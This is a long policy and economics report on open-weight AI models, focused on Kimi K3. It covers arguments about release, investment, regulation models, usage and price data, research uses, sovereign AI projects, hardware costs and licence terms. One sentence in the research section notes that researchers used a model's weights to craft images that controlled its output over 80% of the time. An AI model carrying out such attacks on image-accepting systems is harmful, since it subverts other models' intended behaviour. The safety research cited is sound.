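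However, publishing a model's weights does not give others the hardware needed to run it. Running the most capable version of Kimi K3 takes several million dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, according to Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026). *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China has about 15%. The supply of open models also depends on companies that can stop publishing them at any time. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but not those of Muse Spark, which it introduced in April 2026.

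Concentrating control of powerful models can also both harm and help safety. A company or government that controlled the only powerful models could abuse that position, and Lambert doubts that any one company can be relied on to control such a technology. But a few large companies are easier to regulate than thousands of small ones, and as Artzi observes, it helps to have someone to hold liable when a model breaks into your system. Hugging Face could turn to OpenAI, but it might never have identified an anonymous group running a downloaded model.

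Amodei's greatest fear about power is that an authoritarian government will build the strongest models and use them for military superiority or repression. He argues that this danger does not depend on whether that government publishes any weights, since it could train the most dangerous model in secret.

### Who pays for the next model

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, argues against openness on grounds of innovation rather than safety. The day after K3's launch, he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning they slow AI progress, as The Decoder reported. He reasons that developers recover the cost of a leading model in the few months before competitors catch up and margins shrink, a point he had made in June in a passage that Willison quoted. Free models of similar quality would reduce those earnings, so investors would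 put less money into data centres and future models. Ball thinks one probable result is what he calls "full AI communism", in which the state provides AI as a public service.

Stout answers that when one product becomes cheap, value moves to the products used with it. The free operating system Linux replicates much of what Windows does, yet became the foundation of Android and much of cloud computing. Private contributors also supply open-source software without a state takeover. Stout argues that free substitutes are little threat to the best models if customers keep paying extra for those models, and that if customers stop, the models were not worth the premium.

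However, customers might prefer today's free model and still be worse off in three years if nobody has paid to develop a better one. Volunteers can sustain Linux, but a model's developer has to pay for hardware and energy before anyone can benefit. If open models depend heavily on distilling closed ones, as the US government alleges of K3, lower spending on closed models would eventually hold back open ones too.

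Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, gives a stronger reason to doubt Ball's premise. Weights are free to download, but running the model costs money for every answer, so the company that can run it most cheaply still makes a profit. If three suppliers can produce a unit for $10, $15 and $20, and buyers need output from all three, the price settles near $20 and the cheapest supplier earns about $10 a unit. Thompson expects Anthropic and OpenAI to be among the cheapest. In July, K3's price for output was half that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 reportedly generated considerably more text to reach an answer. If it generated twice as much, the saving on output would disappear.

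Events after the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 also count against a strong version of Ball's claim. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that use of both open and closed models then grew and that demand for computing power did not fall. A milder version could still be true, because spending might have grown even faster without R1.

Lambert, who favours open models, accepts that they reduce both the profits closed developers can reinvest and the money they can raise. He thinks this is good for society because cheap models spread AI through the economy and slower frontier progress gives people more time to solve the problems AI brings. If he is right, the effect Ball describes benefits safety. But Lambert's buffer depends on closed models staying ahead, and open models could shrink that lead by weakening closed developers' finances.

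Some theoretical work suggests that sharing reduces the pressure to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that compete for a prize while their research creates a danger they all share. If every laboratory published its findings at once, none could get ahead of the others by spending more, and the private reason to race would disappear. Publishing weights is far less than full sharing, because laboratories would still keep much of their research private, and in the model that restores the incentive to race.

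### Moving use out of sight

Gomes argues that restricting open models can make AI use less visible without making it much safer, because people still want the capability and copies remain available from other countries. Unless governments offer supervised alternatives, Gomes expects more unapproved use through informal channels, deeper dependence on foreign cloud companies, and a shift to providers that Western regulators cannot reach. Ball shares part of this concern. In the post that onusoz (2026) reproduced, he suggests creating regulatory doubt about Chinese models but warns that too much doubt would drive start-ups to "sketchier providers".

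Gomes's evidence is indirect. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, which shows that people evade hardware controls but not how many would-be buyers gave up. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the consultancy Gartner, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. That supports the claim that employees get around workplace bans, but it concerns public AI tools in general, not open weights specifically.

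Displacement also matters less for some users than for others. A start-up that rents K3 from an American cloud company is partly visible to that company, and would be less visible if it moved to an offshore host. A criminal running K3 on private machines is already hidden from cloud companies. The displacement argument is therefore strong against a ban on use by American businesses. Amodei also considers such a ban useless against misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate US companies. The argument is weaker against withholding a dangerous model before anyone has published an equivalent, because users would have no similar model to move to.

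### When regulation helps both aims, and when it backfires

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a formal model of how companies would respond to regulation to examine which company a safety rule should bind. In the simplest version, a developer builds a general-purpose AI model, a second company adapts it into a product, and the two share the revenue. A safer product earns more revenue, but each company pays for the safety it adds, and that cost grows with the square of the amount.

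Suppose that revenue equals the safety level, each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, and the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Each receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the adapter to bring the finished product's safety to at least 0.4. The developer can stop spending on safety, because the adapter must then supply the whole 0.4. The adapter keeps a profit of only 0.04, while the developer's profit rises to 0.2. The rule has lowered safety from 0.5 to 0.4. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version, some weak rule on the adapter alone will backfire whenever the two companies share revenue.

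If the regulator instead requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both companies would have preferred this outcome from the start, but without a rule the adapter would earn more by cutting back on safety once the developer had contributed its share. Doubling both requirements, however, would eliminate both companies' profits, and raising them further in the same proportion would keep the product off the market.

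This result is a reason for caution about regulating only the uses of AI and not its developers. It applies to open models with some qualifications. The developer of a free model may have no contract with the companies that adapt it and no share of their revenue, so it has less to lose if their products are unsafe. The analysis also assumes that customers pay more for safety and that everyone obeys the rules. Those assumptions might be reasonable for a company that supplies hospitals, but not for a group that uses AI to commit fraud.

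*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) examines the effects of a law that requires openness. It considers a market in which an established developer charges a business to use its model and a competitor arrives later. As the business gains experience with the first model, adapting it further becomes cheaper and switching becomes less attractive. Under some conditions, the developer charges a low fee early on to encourage this. A law requiring full openness can make switching so easy that the developer stops trying to keep the customer and charges a high early fee instead. The business then invests less in adapting the model, and society is worse off overall if this early loss exceeds the later gain from easier switching.

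Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap". The trap can disappear if the business can carry its experience over to the new model. In another version, a small subsidy for using AI can lead the developer to raise its fee by more than the subsidy.

Many laws encourage openness through exemptions instead of requiring it. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) supposes that a regulator exempts models above some standard of openness and imposes a cost on the rest. When the original model is weak, a well-chosen standard can benefit both its developer and the companies that adapt it. When the original model is strong, openness can at best move income from the developer to the adapters. If the standard is demanding and the cost of missing it is low, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the cost, and neither the developer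 nor the adapters gain. Neither this analysis nor the openness trap includes harm from misuse, so a policy that looks good in either could still be unsafe.

### Commercial interests

Almost everyone in this debate stands to gain if their side wins. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Artzi points out that it benefits from having many customers who are each too small to design their own chips. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon can charge for running open models that they did not pay to train. Microsoft also sells software that the closed developers' products increasingly threaten, which gives it a reason to help customers run their own models. Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, is a signatory to the letter, and Lambert previously helped build open models at a research institute. Artzi is a Cornell professor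 who relies on open models for research and also works for Google DeepMind, as he discloses.

OpenAI has interests on both sides. It sells access to closed models and has published smaller open-weight ones. It signed the letter a few days after Ball, one of its executives, argued that open models slow progress.

Anthropic earns its money from closed models, so free competitors could push down its prices. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, says that a ban on open models would protect American AI companies from competition, and that this has never been his goal. He supports tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models. The controls on chips and distillation would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors, whatever his reasons for supporting them.

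A commercial interest is a reason to check the facts offered in support of an argument, though it does not make the argument wrong. Concessions deserve more trust because they weaken the speaker's own case. Examples include Amodei's description of harmless open models as a public good and Lambert's view that an open model alone at the frontier would pose serious risks.

### What argument can settle

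Openness need not make AI safer against every threat, or more dangerous against every threat, so argument can rule out the most general claims on both sides. For example, the same release could reduce the harm from software flaws and increase the danger from pathogens.

The remaining disagreements depend on unknown quantities, including how many attackers have no good substitute for a given model, how long users take to install a patch, and how much a model helps a novice who wants to make a virus. Amodei wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before release, while the signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Tests can estimate some of these quantities in advance. The effect of free models on investment may take years to show, and even then nobody can observe how much companies would have spent without them.

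## What usage, price and research data show about innovation

To show that open release causes innovation, a study would have to compare what people made with open models to what they would have made if developers had kept the weights private. Nobody can run that experiment on the whole AI industry, so researchers count downloads, traffic, spending and publications instead.

Price makes all of these measures harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues' economic model of openness separates two effects that most usage data mix together. Access to the weights makes a model cheaper to adapt, while a lower fee leaves more revenue for the business that uses it. A closed developer could cut its fee without publishing its weights. Good evidence for the benefits of openness itself would be work that people could not have done through a closed model at the same price, or a price that no closed developer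 would have offered without open competitors.

*Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that few studies cover the economic impact of open-weight models. It points to indirect signs, such as the nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the programming site GitHub in 2024, about twice as many as in 2023. But a project can publish its own code and still depend on a closed model, so this count doesn't show how many projects use open-weight models.

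### Downloads and derived models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face from November 2023 to March 2026. Cumulative downloads reached 2.04 billion, six times the total a year earlier. The report also gives a total of more than 3 billion for the same models and period, perhaps because the lower figure leaves out suspicious spikes in the older data. Lambert and Brand did not filter the data from August 2025 onward the same way, so the sixfold growth may be somewhat overstated.

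Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download. A test program that fetches the same small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that copies a model to its servers once and uses it for every customer adds only one. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of downloads, although the open models that compete with the best closed ones are far larger.

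Counting derived models comes closer to measuring innovation, because somebody has to do some work to make one. Lambert and Brand count derived models that name their parent model and have more than five downloads, excluding copies that are only repackaged to run on home computers. By February 2026, 69% of new derived models were built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, up from 1% in January 2024. The count is still noisy, and a jump in June 2024 was mostly spam.

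A large number of derived models can also include a lot of repetition. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) maps the family tree of models on Hugging Face to find which ones redirected later work and which reinforced its existing direction. It concludes that open access can coexist with strong concentration and path dependence, in which early choices constrain later ones. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that downloads became less concentrated for some years, then more concentrated in 2025. The share of downloads that were of models with disclosed training data fell from 79% to a recent 39%, which limits what outsiders can learn about the models being downloaded.

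### Tokens and dollars

AI companies usually bill software developers by the token, a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Some services let customers send requests to many models through one connection, so they can measure how use divides between open and closed models. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) uses data from one such service, OpenRouter. Tunguz, a technology investor, later published a snapshot of OpenRouter's traffic that covers only models identified by name.

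Vercel sells a similar service and publishes monthly figures, including those for June in *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and for July in *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The August figures come from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026) summarises an index from Databricks, which sells data and AI software to large companies. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with stakes in Anthropic and OpenRouter, published *2026* (2026), whose core data come from a survey of 400 US business decision-makers.

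| Data | Period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, from Nagle and Yue | May–September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| OpenRouter, from Tunguz | June 2026 | 69% | Not given |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | Just under 4% |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel, from Kitson | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| Databricks, from Blake | July 2026 | 7.3% | Not given |
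| Databricks, from Blake | November 2026 | 30.9% | Not given |
| Menlo Ventures | September 2026 | 19% | 4% |

Every series rises, but the levels differ widely. In July, the open share was five times as high at Vercel as at Databricks. The main reason is probably that their customers differ. Vercel's customers can switch models by changing one line of code, and OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy. Frank Nagle told MIT Sloan that OpenRouter attracts people who are more willing than most to use open models. OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market he studied.

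Counting methods also differ. Vercel's June and July shares include only four Chinese companies that serve their own models, so they leave out Alibaba's Qwen and any open model that another company hosts. The August report gives April's share as 13%, while earlier editions gave 11%, so Vercel has revised its data or method, which could account for part of the jump to 56%. None of these services can measure the use of models that people run on their own machines.

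Most of the gap between open models' share of tokens and their share of spending comes from price. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Menlo survey, gives average prices of about $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, out of every 100 million tokens, the 19 million that open models handle cost $2.47 and the other 81 million cost $56.70, so open models account for 4% of spending.

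Open models' share of tokens can exaggerate how much work they do. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, now generate 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, and some models use far more tokens than others. Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many per request as the earlier Kimi K2.5, partly because customers gave it longer jobs. Open models' share of spending can understate their work, because a model that does the same job for a fifth of the price counts for a fifth as much.

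Open models rank differently by downloads than by spending. Qwen had 46% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, but only 3% of what US businesses in the Menlo survey spent on open models. Kimi had far fewer downloads than Qwen but 61% of the spending. Students and hobbyists around the world can run a small Qwen model on a laptop, while a company that wants an open model for difficult work rents a large one.

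Adoption of open models is lower when measured by firms than by tokens. A few heavy users can account for much of the token traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that, among customers of Ramp, a company that manages business spending, 6.1% of those that bought any AI in July 2026 paid a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5% in January. About one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in June. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, interviewed executives in August and found such models still "far from the norm" in large companies. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, 58% of the 259 executives who answered a question about their choice of models expected to use more open-weight ones, according to EconoTimes' *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use* (2026).

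### What a firm saves by switching

Suppose a firm uses AI to answer 100,000 customer complaints a day at 10,000 tokens each, or 1 billion tokens in total. At the average prices from the Menlo survey, this costs $700 a day with closed models and $130 with open ones. Switching to open models would save the firm $570 a day, or about $208,000 a year.

That assumes the open model needs the same number of tokens. If it needs twice as many, the saving falls to $440 a day, and if it needs 5.4 times as many, the saving disappears. Mistakes can matter more than tokens, because the firm saves only about half a cent per complaint. If each mistake costs $1 to fix, one extra mistake in every 175 complaints cancels the saving. This may be why customers keep paying for closed models where errors are expensive. In Vercel's June data, Anthropic took at least 72% of spending on coding agents, back-office agents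 and app generation.

Average prices also compare different kinds of models. In a closer comparison, Vercel put the price of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 at about a fifth of the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. At that price, GLM-5.2 is cheaper for a given task if it does the task equally well and uses less than about five times as many tokens.

The telecommunications company AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day. It runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and aims to reach 70% within a year. These figures come from 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting. At the Menlo averages, a company processing that many tokens would pay about $9.4 million a year less using only open models than using only closed ones.

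Savings can fund an innovation or make a new product affordable, but they are not innovations themselves. In January, the dating app Tinder expected to spend $1 million on AI in 2026, but by July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year. It has begun sending some user requests to open models. Without a cheaper option, Tinder might have dropped some AI features or kept them and earned less, and the price data can't show which.

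The best-known estimate of the total saving comes from Nagle and Yue. They calculated what OpenRouter customers would have saved by switching from closed models to open ones that were cheaper and scored higher on standard tests. Average prices would have fallen by more than 70%. For the whole market in 2025, they estimate a saving of $24.8 billion, with a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion under other assumptions. The main estimate takes the size of the market from an earlier Menlo survey. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.

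The $24.8 billion is money that customers could have saved but did not. Nagle and Yue also estimated how much customers already saved by using open models instead of closed ones. They put this at between $350 million and $1.23 billion, at most a twentieth of the headline figure. The larger estimate is based only on price and test scores, so Nagle and Yue acknowledge that it overstates the possible savings if customers stay with closed models because they are more reliable or because switching would take months of work. They also leave out the value of fine-tuning and of the knowledge that spreads from open models, which they think might be larger than the savings.

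*State of AI* (2026) supports the view that buyers care about more than price. Across the models on OpenRouter, those priced 10% lower had only 0.5–0.7% more use. This compares different models, so it does not show what would happen if one model became cheaper. The rise in open models' share since Nagle and Yue measured buyers' reluctance to use them suggests that some of that reluctance was temporary.

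### Whether closed models would have become cheap anyway

Firms that want to spend less can also choose a smaller closed model. In July 2026, a set of tokens that cost $100 at Vercel's average price would have cost about $17 on OpenAI's closed GPT-5-Nano and about $6 on DeepSeek's open V4 Flash. Switching to the open model would have saved about $94, but a firm whose work GPT-5-Nano could handle would have saved about $83 by switching to that instead. When customers cut back on Claude Fable 5 in August, more of them moved to Anthropic's Opus 5, at about half the price, than to any other model.

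However, GPT-5-Nano might cost more if it had no open competitors. In 2025, Nagle and Yue found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Competition between companies selling the same model should push its price towards the cost of running it, which could force closed developers to charge less for comparable models.

Vercel's data show little sign that open models pushed down prices for the best closed models in the summer of 2026. The price per token for those closed models rose by about 12% in June, while the use of open models grew quickly. In July, the average price across all models fell by 13.6%, but almost all of that drop came from customers switching to cheaper models. Two months of data from one service cannot rule out a slower effect, but they do not support the idea that open competition immediately makes all AI cheaper.

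### Firms that build on open weights

A firm that only rents an open model to answer questions benefits more from its low price than from its openness. The case for openness is stronger when a firm changes the weights. In the Menlo survey, 10% of AI developers trained models further in 2026, up from 6% in 2025, and 91% of those developers relied on outside partners to do it. A prominent example is Cursor, an American maker of AI programming tools that based its own model on a Chinese open-weight one. Cursor could have built a product on a closed model, but it would have had less control over the training and depended on companies that also sell programming tools.

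*Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (2026) examines US share prices around DeepSeek's release in January 2025. Companies that used generative AI or planned to do so gained 1.2% on average relative to those with little exposure to it. The gain was larger for companies that were short of money, which a low price could explain. It was also larger for companies with confidential information to protect, which suggests more directly that openness mattered, because a company can run an open model without sending its data to anyone. Still, share prices reflect investors' expectations, and DeepSeek's release also brought the news that a strong model could cost much less than people had thought.

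Start-ups may gain no advantage from a tool that everyone can use. In *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with open AI tools?*, Impink and Langburd Wright (2025) found that start-ups aiming at broad markets raised about 30% more funding if they adopted generative AI within six months of its release. But they warn that widespread use may make start-ups harder to tell apart, and that AI may hinder fundraising when competitors can easily copy the advantage. Customers could still benefit from the resulting competition, so weak results for start-ups do not mean the public gained little.

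### Research that needs the weights

Research is the clearest case of work that depends on openness, because some experiments are impossible without the weights. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) examined highly cited papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight families of open models. Of 557 papers, 258 used the models in ways that required access to the weights. These totals include a few papers counted under more than one family.

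| Use of the weights | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% |
| Examining the model's internal workings | 27% |
| Compressing the model so that it needs less computing power | 27% |
| Other modifications | 16% |
| Further general training on large amounts of text | 8% |
| Combining models, or linking text with images | 8% |
| Testing hardware | 1% |

Many papers did several of these things. For comparison, Miller and colleagues looked at 137 papers that used closed models, and almost all of those only sent prompts and studied the answers. No paper in the main closed-model sample fine-tuned a model, even though OpenAI sold a limited fine-tuning service. Miller and colleagues found eight that did through a separate search.

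In 2021, researchers at Stanford used OpenAI's open GPT-2 to develop prefix-tuning, which adapts a model to a task without changing most of its weights. Other papers have cited their work more than 4,000 times. A team at Ohio State University fine-tuned open models on chemistry problems, and one of the resulting models beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. Safety researchers also used a model's weights to design images that let them control its output more than 80% of the time, which revealed a weakness in models that accept images from strangers.

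The percentages do not measure how much research would disappear without open models. Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open model, since researchers could have done that with a closed one. Closed developers could also give scientists deeper access, though they have commercial reasons not to. Employees of closed developers can do all of this research on their companies' models, but other scientists then have to rely on what the companies choose to publish.

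Much research would still be possible under a rule that delayed only the most capable open models. GPT-2, from 2019, accounted for 49 of the 258 papers, and most of the models in the study had between 7 and 70 billion weights, few enough for them to run on one or a handful of specialised chips. The delay would limit some research, however, because some behaviour may appear only in the strongest models. Miller and colleagues also argue that better models allow researchers to learn more.

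### The problem of cause

Competitions provide the closest thing to an experiment on openness. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) studies contests that alternated between phases in which competitors could see the leading solutions and phases in which they could not. The open phases produced about 2.3 times as many new records over the same length of time. Comparing phases of the same contest rules out many other explanations, such as differences in prize money or problem difficulty.

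The contest results apply less directly to AI models, because contestants shared complete solutions to a problem with a clear score, whereas the developer of an open-weight model usually withholds the training data and much of the method. Counting records also treats a tiny improvement the same as a breakthrough, and access to the leader's solution makes tiny improvements especially easy. The contests are good evidence that sharing speeds up incremental progress, but weaker evidence about whether it leads to new directions.

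It is hard to separate what open models contribute to progress in AI itself from what they take from closed models. Nagle and Yue found that open models' average lag behind closed models on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 27 weeks in early 2024 to 13 weeks in early 2025. They think increased investment by Chinese companies drove the recent gains. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, could also have contributed, since it can begin as soon as a new closed model is on sale.

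If much of open models' performance comes from distillation, meaning training on closed models' answers, then some of the products people credit to open release also depend on closed developers' spending, though users benefit just as much. Researchers could measure this dependence by training similar models with and without closed models' answers and comparing the results, or by examining training records, which most open developers keep private.

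Spending is a poor measure of the value of free software, so economists have used other methods, such as estimating what users would pay to replace it. These methods can help value open models too, but the results for open-source software do not carry over directly, partly because models go out of date so fast. A good software library can remain in use for decades, whereas 81% of the tokens at Vercel in July 2026 ran on models that had not been on the service six months earlier. An estimate of what it would cost to replace today's open models could therefore be badly out of date within a year, and the benefits depend heavily on whether developers keep releasing new ones.

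## Who gains access, and on what terms

Most of the spending and traffic data come from businesses that could have paid for a closed model. Inclusion concerns people and institutions with fewer choices, such as speakers of languages that large companies neglect, universities with little computing power, and governments that don't want a foreign company to control a service they rely on. Governments are the easiest of these to study because they announce what they build.

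### National projects

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation in Washington, tracks government-backed projects outside the United States and China that aim to reduce dependence on foreign AI. Its *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), which covers computing infrastructure, models and data, listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions in January 2026, including 50 language models. Pablo Chavez, who co-wrote the index, analyses these 50 models in Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. Of the 40 whose developers disclosed how they built them, 19 start from an existing open-weight model, 17 start from scratch, and 4 do both.

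At least 23 of the 50 projects used weights that somebody else had published. If the ten that disclose nothing did too, the total is 33, or about two-thirds. Meta's Llama is the most common base. Greece's Krikri and Chile's Latam-GPT use it, while Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland have built on Mistral's models. Of the 50 projects, 43 publish their own weights or promise to.

By mid-2026 the index had grown to 184 projects in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). The ten countries that joined in the first half of the year, including Ghana, Nepal and Paraguay, are all lower- or middle-income. But the index doesn't count the people who use the projects, and 80% of the new projects were for infrastructure rather than models. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based partly on a June 2026 workshop, warns that many national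 efforts lack clear funding and technical expertise.

Switzerland trained a model called Apertus from scratch, and the canton of Ticino fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents. Apertus is well behind the best models, but CNAS reports that Ticino's version translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout does.

### Languages, universities and small firms

The evidence for inclusion is strongest for languages, because many national projects exist mainly to serve one. Uganda's project builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Morocco has partnered with Mistral to develop models in Arabic, Darija and Amazigh. These projects show that people can adapt open models to neglected languages, but their existence doesn't show how well the results work or how many speakers use them.

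Universities can download the same weights as a large company, but they may lack the hardware to run them. The University of Cape Town is building a shared computing centre for African researchers with a grant of about $4.2 million. It aims for about 100 users in the first year and 300, from at least five institutions, by the third. Abu Dhabi's government cloud has a budget of $3.54 billion, more than 800 times as much. Both funding figures come from CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, which also finds that the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment in such projects.

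There is more argument than data about small firms. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) makes the usual case that hospitals, factories and small businesses can run modest models themselves and save larger systems for harder tasks. This is plausible, but the article gives no figures on how many have done so, and its author works for Reflection, a company that develops open-weight models.

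### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is free to download, but few organisations can run it. Its 2.8 trillion weights would need 5.6 terabytes of memory in the common 16-bit format. Moonshot publishes them in a 4-bit format, which would reduce the total to 1.4 terabytes. The files come to 1.56 terabytes, partly because the format also stores numbers that set the scale for each group of weights.

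K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token, which reduces the computation required but not the memory. Much of the model consists of 896 "experts", and each token uses 16 of them. Featherless' *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally* explains that all 896 have to be in fast memory because nobody can predict which 16 the next token will use.

K3's weights take up 1,560 gigabytes. An H200, one of Nvidia's AI chips, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill just over 11 chips. The chips normally come in servers of eight, so anyone running K3 themselves needs two servers. Featherless, which sells hosting, estimates that two cost about $740,000 to buy or $35,000 to $50,000 a month to rent. The company benefits if readers conclude that running K3 themselves is too expensive, but a deployment report that a user posted on Hugging Face confirms the amount of hardware. In that deployment,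 the weights took up about 103 gigabytes on each of 16 H200s.

Two servers are also close to the minimum. In its K3 announcement, Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for efficient service. At the H200 price, 64 chips would cost about $3 million, which fits Semafor's estimate of several million dollars.

An organisation would also have to use K3 heavily before renting servers became cheaper than paying by the token. The user's 16 chips produced 147 tokens a second when answering 54 requests at once, or about 380 million tokens in 30 days of continuous use. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of output, so the same output would cost about $5,700, plus a charge for input, while renting the servers would cost at least $35,000. A better setup would narrow the gap, because speed was still rising with the number of requests when the test ended, and newer chips are faster. But a hospital with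 a few hundred questions a day would still pay more to rent servers than to pay by the token, in exchange for privacy and control.

Smaller models are much easier to own. The table gives the memory needed for the weights alone, at 4 bits per weight. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the table's 688-billion-weight model, which comes from the South Korean government's national model project.

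| Number of weights | Memory at 4 bits each | Hardware that can hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 120 billion | 60 GB | A laptop with 128 GB of memory |
| 688 billion (A.X K2) | 344 GB | One server with eight AI chips |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1,400 GB | Two servers with eight H200 chips each |

*The best AI you can own is Chinese* (Ferrari, 2026) reports that manufacturers planned to sell more than thirty kinds of laptop in autumn 2026 that could run a model of about 120 billion weights. Ferrari also argues that almost no organisation needs a general-purpose model, because a small one fine-tuned on its own data will do its work better. Ticino's translator supports this claim for one narrow task. The claim is less likely to hold for work that depends on general ability, such as finding unknown flaws in software. A small organisation may therefore be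 able to own a good translator but still have to rent its best cyber defence.

People can also compress K3 further, at a loss of quality. A version at roughly 2 bits per weight takes up 861 gigabytes and fits on one server, but does measurably worse on long chains of reasoning. The smallest version is 466 gigabytes, which would still fill 15 of the largest consumer graphics cards.

### What the licence asks of hosting companies

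Most people who want K3 will therefore use it through a hosting company, and Moonshot's licence conditions mainly target these companies. Under the Kimi K3 licence, anyone may use, change and sell the model, and an organisation that uses it only internally pays nothing. A company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before selling direct access to the model if it and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million in any 12 months. All revenue counts, so a cloud company with sales of $25 million needs the agreement even if K3 brings in only $10,000. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3".

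The requirement for an agreement is new. Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the Kimi K2 licence, a year earlier, added only the rule about displaying the name. *Kimi's Tightrope* (Interconnected) calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. In August 2026 Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, seeking up to 30% of K3 revenue, according to a Reuters story cited in China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026).

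Fees like this could weaken the price competition that open weights are supposed to create. If a host charged $15 per million tokens and gave Moonshot 30%, it would have $10.50 left for chips, electricity and other costs. When Moonshot released the weights, Willison found seven hosts on OpenRouter, most charging the same price as Moonshot. 华尔街见闻's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, a Chinese news report, found that prices were still close together a month later, with a few hosts slightly cheaper. It found no evidence that Moonshot sets its partners' prices.

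The agreements also give governments a way to cut off access. Interconnected points out that US courts might treat a free download as information, which the government may not be able to block, whereas a contract with a company on a sanctions list is clearly a business transaction. If the United States sanctioned Moonshot, small firms that use K3 through an American host could suddenly lose access. A large firm that had already copied the weights to its own servers would be in a stronger position.

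### Dependence after the download

A downloaded model gives its user some independence from the developer. Sharma (2026) accepts this in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* but argues that the weights are one layer of a system whose other layers cost money. The user still needs chips, a data centre or cloud account, trained engineers and, before long, a better model.

Chips are the hardest of these to replace. Nvidia supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects in the index. CNAS concludes that a country that builds its own data centre to escape American cloud companies usually becomes dependent on American hardware instead.

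The need for new versions creates a different kind of dependence. A government can keep a 2026 model indefinitely, but by 2028 the model may be far behind those used in other countries. The government then relies on a developer for newer models, and the developer may stop publishing them, as Meta did with Muse Spark. Alibaba kept its largest models closed from late 2025 and promised to open the next one in July 2026. In October 2026, China drafted export controls that could also affect supply.

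Closed models have all of these problems and can also be withdrawn at any time. Stanford FSI reports that when the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, other countries worried mainly that Washington held a "kill switch". Chatham House says even US allies are increasingly concerned about a 2018 law that lets American authorities demand data from US companies wherever they store it. For governments with these worries, an open model is an improvement even if it leaves them far from independent.

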